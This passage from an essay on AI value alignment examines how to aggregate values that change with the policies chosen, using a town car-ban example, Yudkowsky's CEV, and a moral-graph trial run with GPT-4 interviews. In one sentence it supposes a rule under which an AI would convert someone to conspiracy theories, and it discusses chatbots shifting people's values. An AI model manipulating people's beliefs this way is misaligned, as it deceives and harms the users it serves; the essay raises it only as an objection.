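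Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) proposes handling such cases by taking a weighted average of what a person's past, present and future selves value. Suppose giving the land away is worth 10 to the young man and −6 to the older one. With equal weights the total is +4, and his wife should keep her promise. If the older man counts double because he will be around for twice as long, the total is −2 and she should break it. It is hard to think of a neutral way to choose between these weights, since each man would choose the ones that favour him.

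The Russian's later values may also depend on the decision. If he gives the land away at 25 and spends his life among the peasants, he may never become the conservative who regrets it.

### A policy that creates its own supporters

The same thing can happen to a whole town. A council, for example, might be deciding whether to ban cars from the town centre. Each supporter of the ban gains 1 from it and each opponent loses 1. If the council bans cars, people get used to quiet streets and 60% come to support the ban, but if it doesn't, only 40% support one.

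By the standards of the people who live with the ban, its average effect is

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = +0.2.

By the standards of the people who live without it, the average effect would be

0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2.

So the town will be glad of its choice whether or not it bans cars. Aggregation gives a clear answer for each population, but the council is choosing which population there will be. Arrow's theorem isn't the obstacle, because there are only two options, and neither are the weights, because everybody counts equally.

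In the simplest version of the case, 40 people in every 100 support the ban whatever happens and 40 oppose it whatever happens. The other 20 like whichever arrangement they live with, which gives that arrangement a majority of 60 to 40. Asking what those 20 really want doesn't help unless the way they would come to like the ban differs in some relevant respect from the way they would come to like the traffic.

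The council could choose whichever option leaves people more satisfied. If 70% would come to support the ban, people living with it would gain 0.4 on average from having it, while people living without it would gain only 0.2 from not having it. But this rule favours whatever is best at winning people over, and under it an AI should also convert Bob to conspiracy theories.

A policy can also undermine its own support. If 40% of residents would support the ban if it were in place and 60% if it weren't, most residents would regret either choice. In Yudkowsky's terms, the town's wishes would be muddled.

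### Choosing when to count

The council could hold a survey before doing anything and treat the result as final. If 45% of people support the ban today, the average is −0.1 and the cars stay. Nobody could then improve a policy's score by changing people's minds. But fixing values at one date also preserves that generation's mistakes. A procedure that had fixed American values in 1972 would still count that year's support for a ban on interracial marriage.

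It seems better to keep asking people what they value. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers and concluded that value alignment is an ongoing process between people and machines, which fits this approach. Continual updating lets people correct earlier errors, but it would lead the town to approve of whatever the council had already done. If a mayor bans cars for a few years as an experiment, the next survey finds 60% in favour and the ban stays. If she doesn't, no survey ever finds a majority for a ban. If instead people turned against the ban while it was in force and favoured it again once it was lifted, the council would keep imposing and lifting it.

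Averaging over time would at least stop this back and forth. If the town has the ban for a share *s* of the years in the average, and opinion adjusts quickly, average support is 0.4 + 0.2*s*. The average score is therefore

−0.2 + 0.4*s*,

which is positive when the ban is in force for more than half of the time. So a mayor who wants the average to favour her ban only has to keep it in place long enough. If the average includes future years, the council has to decide whether there will be a ban in those years before it can calculate whether there should be.

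Klingefjord and colleagues object instead that averaging throws away what people have learned. They say it would mean choosing "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge". This is a good objection if later values are usually wiser, but if values merely drift, there is no reason to expect the newest ones to be wiser.

### Acting on what people share

Another approach is to ignore the values that change and act only on those that nearly everyone holds under either policy. Townspeople may disagree about cars but agree, with or without the ban, that they don't want children run over. The council could then add crossings and speed limits without worrying about which population it was creating.

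This is probably the safest of the responses, but it gives the council no guidance on the ban, and inaction isn't neutral. If the council does nothing because there is no agreement, the cars stay and the town becomes one where 60% of people want them. The shared core is also less definite than it looks, since people who all want children to be safe may disagree about how much inconvenience to drivers this justifies.

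People who don't agree can bargain. In *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Sarma (2017) argues that aligning AI with human values requires a set of outcomes that everyone finds satisfactory, not universal agreement. Whether such a set exists depends on resources. Two people who each want an apple may well conflict if there is only one apple, but not if there are two. A rich enough town whose residents disagree about cars could build a car-free district next to an ordinary one.

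More resources don't help when people's values concern how others live. In a study by Klingefjord and colleagues, a chatbot interviewed a Christian woman who wanted ChatGPT to help Christians follow their faith. She said that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow theirs would violate her own. Giving each religion its own city therefore wouldn't satisfy her.

The result of a bargain also depends on what happens if it fails. If the cars stay unless both sides agree, opponents of the ban can get their way by refusing every offer, and supporters can do the same if the ban is the default. The 20 people whose views depend on the outcome don't know which side to bargain for. Klingefjord and colleagues point out that bargaining also limits how many people can take part, because they have to tell one another which trade-offs they would accept.

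Yudkowsky considered the most generous bargain, in which an AI grants each individual's extrapolated wishes separately. He rejected it as a starting point because the programmers would have to decide permanently how individuals may affect one another. He thought humanity could choose to move from a collective procedure to an individual one, but couldn't move back. He also doubted that an individual procedure would be good for infants, who don't yet want to become adults.

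### Why CEV makes blocking easier than steering

How CEV handles disagreement depends partly on the kind of action people disagree about. In Yudkowsky's terms, people's wishes cohere when many extrapolated people strongly agree, their wishes are clear and predictable, and there is no strong opposition. A minor, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. He gives no formula, but suppose the AI multiplies each group's percentage by the strength of its preference, then halves the result if the preference is muddled. If the 60% have a preference of strength 1 and the 10% have one of strength 4, the totals are 30 and 40.

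Influence means the AI's actions to serve the wishes that cohere. As in the cheesecake example, the AI needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. As a range of futures gets narrower, the AI needs less agreement to prevent it and more agreement to steer humanity into it.

Requiring more agreement to act than to block an action is attractive where mistakes are hard to undo. Suppose the AI needs 75% agreement to bring something about but only 30% to stop it. If the council wants to demolish a medieval market hall, 30% of the town can save it. The town can still demolish it later if enough people change their minds, so the rule keeps the choice open for people whose values nobody knows yet.

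The car ban is a harder case. Banning cars in a town that has them would need 75% support, as would lifting an existing ban, and neither proposal would get it. The rule keeps whatever is already there, so an accident long ago may decide whether the town has cars. It helps planners of a new town even less, because they can describe either layout as the one that needs 75% support. A rule that makes blocking easy can also protect an injustice. If it had applied to people's actual wishes, determined slaveholders could have blocked abolition for as long as they made up 30% of those counted. Yudkowsky would reply that CEV counts slaveholders' extrapolated wishes instead, which may be right but relies on extrapolation to remove the opposition.

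Yudkowsky later worried that these rules would make it too hard to replace the programmers' first attempt with a better procedure, since people who can change the rules only by compromise will find it almost impossible to stop compromising. He came to think that a strong enough majority might need to be able to rewrite the procedure entirely. But giving a majority more power to rewrite the rules leaves a minority with less protection.

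### Asking people which changes are improvements

None of these methods records whether the 20 townspeople who change their minds have learned anything. Klingefjord and colleagues tried to collect this information in a US trial funded by OpenAI. The Meaning Alignment Institute, where they worked on the project, published early results in October 2023.

The researchers recruited 500 people who were representative of Americans in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions a user might ask ChatGPT. The questions came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old wouldn't do his homework, and someone asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used. A chatbot running on GPT-4 then interviewed participants about how ChatGPT should respond. If they answered with a slogan, it asked about choices they had made and what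 they had paid attention to when making them. It used their answers to write a "values card", a short list of things to attend to, which they could correct. About 97% ended up with a card. Merging cards that meant the same thing left 85 values.

GPT-4 then wrote stories about people who moved from one of these values to another. Each participant read three and said whether the person in each had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues count a new value as wiser than an old one in some context if a person who has learned to choose by the new value no longer needs the old one there. The new value might clarify what mattered about the old one, or balance it against something else. In the homework case, participants thought a parent became wiser by moving from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity, because both were about helping the child achieve something. They didn't rank igniting curiosity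 against fostering a healthy family.

When a majority agreed that changing from one value to another was an improvement, the researchers drew an arrow from the first to the second. The 100 arrows formed a "moral graph". To find the best values, they then used PageRank, originally designed to rank web pages. An arrow from A to B counts for more if other arrows lead to A, much as a recommendation counts for more if it comes from someone others recommend.

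The graph had only one small cycle. Of the participants, 89.1% felt the process represented them well, and 89% thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. *OpenAI x DFT*, the Meaning Alignment Institute's early report, reports that 75% of participants said they gained substantial respect for people across the political divide. Among people who had had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "informed autonomy". It rose towards the top of the PageRank results as more people took part, but slipped slightly when the researchers simply counted votes. They take this as a sign that the method finds expertise without anyone having to identify the experts.

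This is an impressive amount of agreement on subjects such as abortion, but there is little evidence for each arrow. The 500 participants read three stories each and made about 1,500 judgements, or at most 15 per arrow on average. If Americans were evenly split on whether some change was an improvement, 15 of them would still produce a majority in favour about half the time. The stories are a bigger worry, because GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. Showing other participants an equally persuasive story about the opposite change would be a useful check.

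The interviews could also have altered the values they were meant to record. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) claim such an effect in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. A single interview also can't show whether a person would have described the same value a week later. A follow-up could use the design of *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), which gave people some of the same choices, over up to ten sessions, about which patient should get a kidney.

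Even with perfect data, the method might not settle the car ban. It is better to ask whether the 20 became wiser when they came to like quiet streets than to ask how many people like them. But the people who judge this also live in the town. If those who live with the ban call the change an improvement and those who live without it don't, the council will have to choose between two moral graphs, just as it would have had to choose between two opinion polls.

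### Whether the agreement would carry over

Klingefjord and colleagues studied only Americans, and say it remains to be seen how well the process would work in countries such as Nigeria or China. The World Values Survey gives some reason for doubt. Pakistanis have come to put more emphasis on obedience in children, so a majority there might think that a parent who gave up discipline for curiosity had become less wise. Combining their judgements with those of Americans would then create a circle. The method has no way to resolve circles, so Klingefjord and colleagues suggest either building separate models for different people or deciding another way, such as by a vote. A vote would bring back the problems the moral graph was meant to avoid.

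Agreement might not carry over to another time either. Americans in 1972 would probably have drawn some of the arrows differently, and there is no obvious reason to expect Americans in 2080 to draw them as people did in 2023.

No later trial with people seems to have tested this. In the funding proposal *Wise AI*, Klingefjord planned to train a model on artificial data built from the same theory and pay raters to evaluate it, but the final report posted with the proposal gives no results. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) still use the American trial as their case study. They argue that a good model of values should distinguish a change that someone would endorse on reflection from one caused by pressure or manipulation. They describe such approaches as "still mostly theoretical".

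### Matching the response to the source of the change

The best response depends partly on why the 20 townspeople change their minds. If they have learned that the ban makes the air cleaner, their values may not have changed, and the council can tell everyone this before the count.

If the values that matter are genetic adaptations near equilibrium, acting on the shared core makes the most sense, and the choice of date hardly matters. Bargaining could deal with the many questions that evolved values leave open. Averaging over time also works fairly well for values that fluctuate around a fixed equilibrium, because the fluctuations cancel out. It works badly after a permanent change in circumstances, because it mixes people's present values with values that suited the old circumstances.

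If values are conditional adaptations, the council needs to specify circumstances more than dates. A moral graph suits this account better than a poll because each arrow applies only in a certain context. The graph could record that generosity to strangers is wise in peacetime without implying that it is wise in war. But it can't determine which circumstances to bring about, and the council is making that choice when it considers the ban.

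On the feedback-loop account, earlier decisions have influenced every survey, so neither choosing one date nor averaging across dates removes their influence. Continual updating combined with CEV's blocking rule looks like the best choice. It doesn't require anybody to know where values will settle, and it slows down the changes that are hardest to reverse. It is weakest against a long series of small changes. If the council closes one street a year, the objectors to any single closure may never reach 30% of the town, and each closure may win over a few of the people who would have objected to the next.
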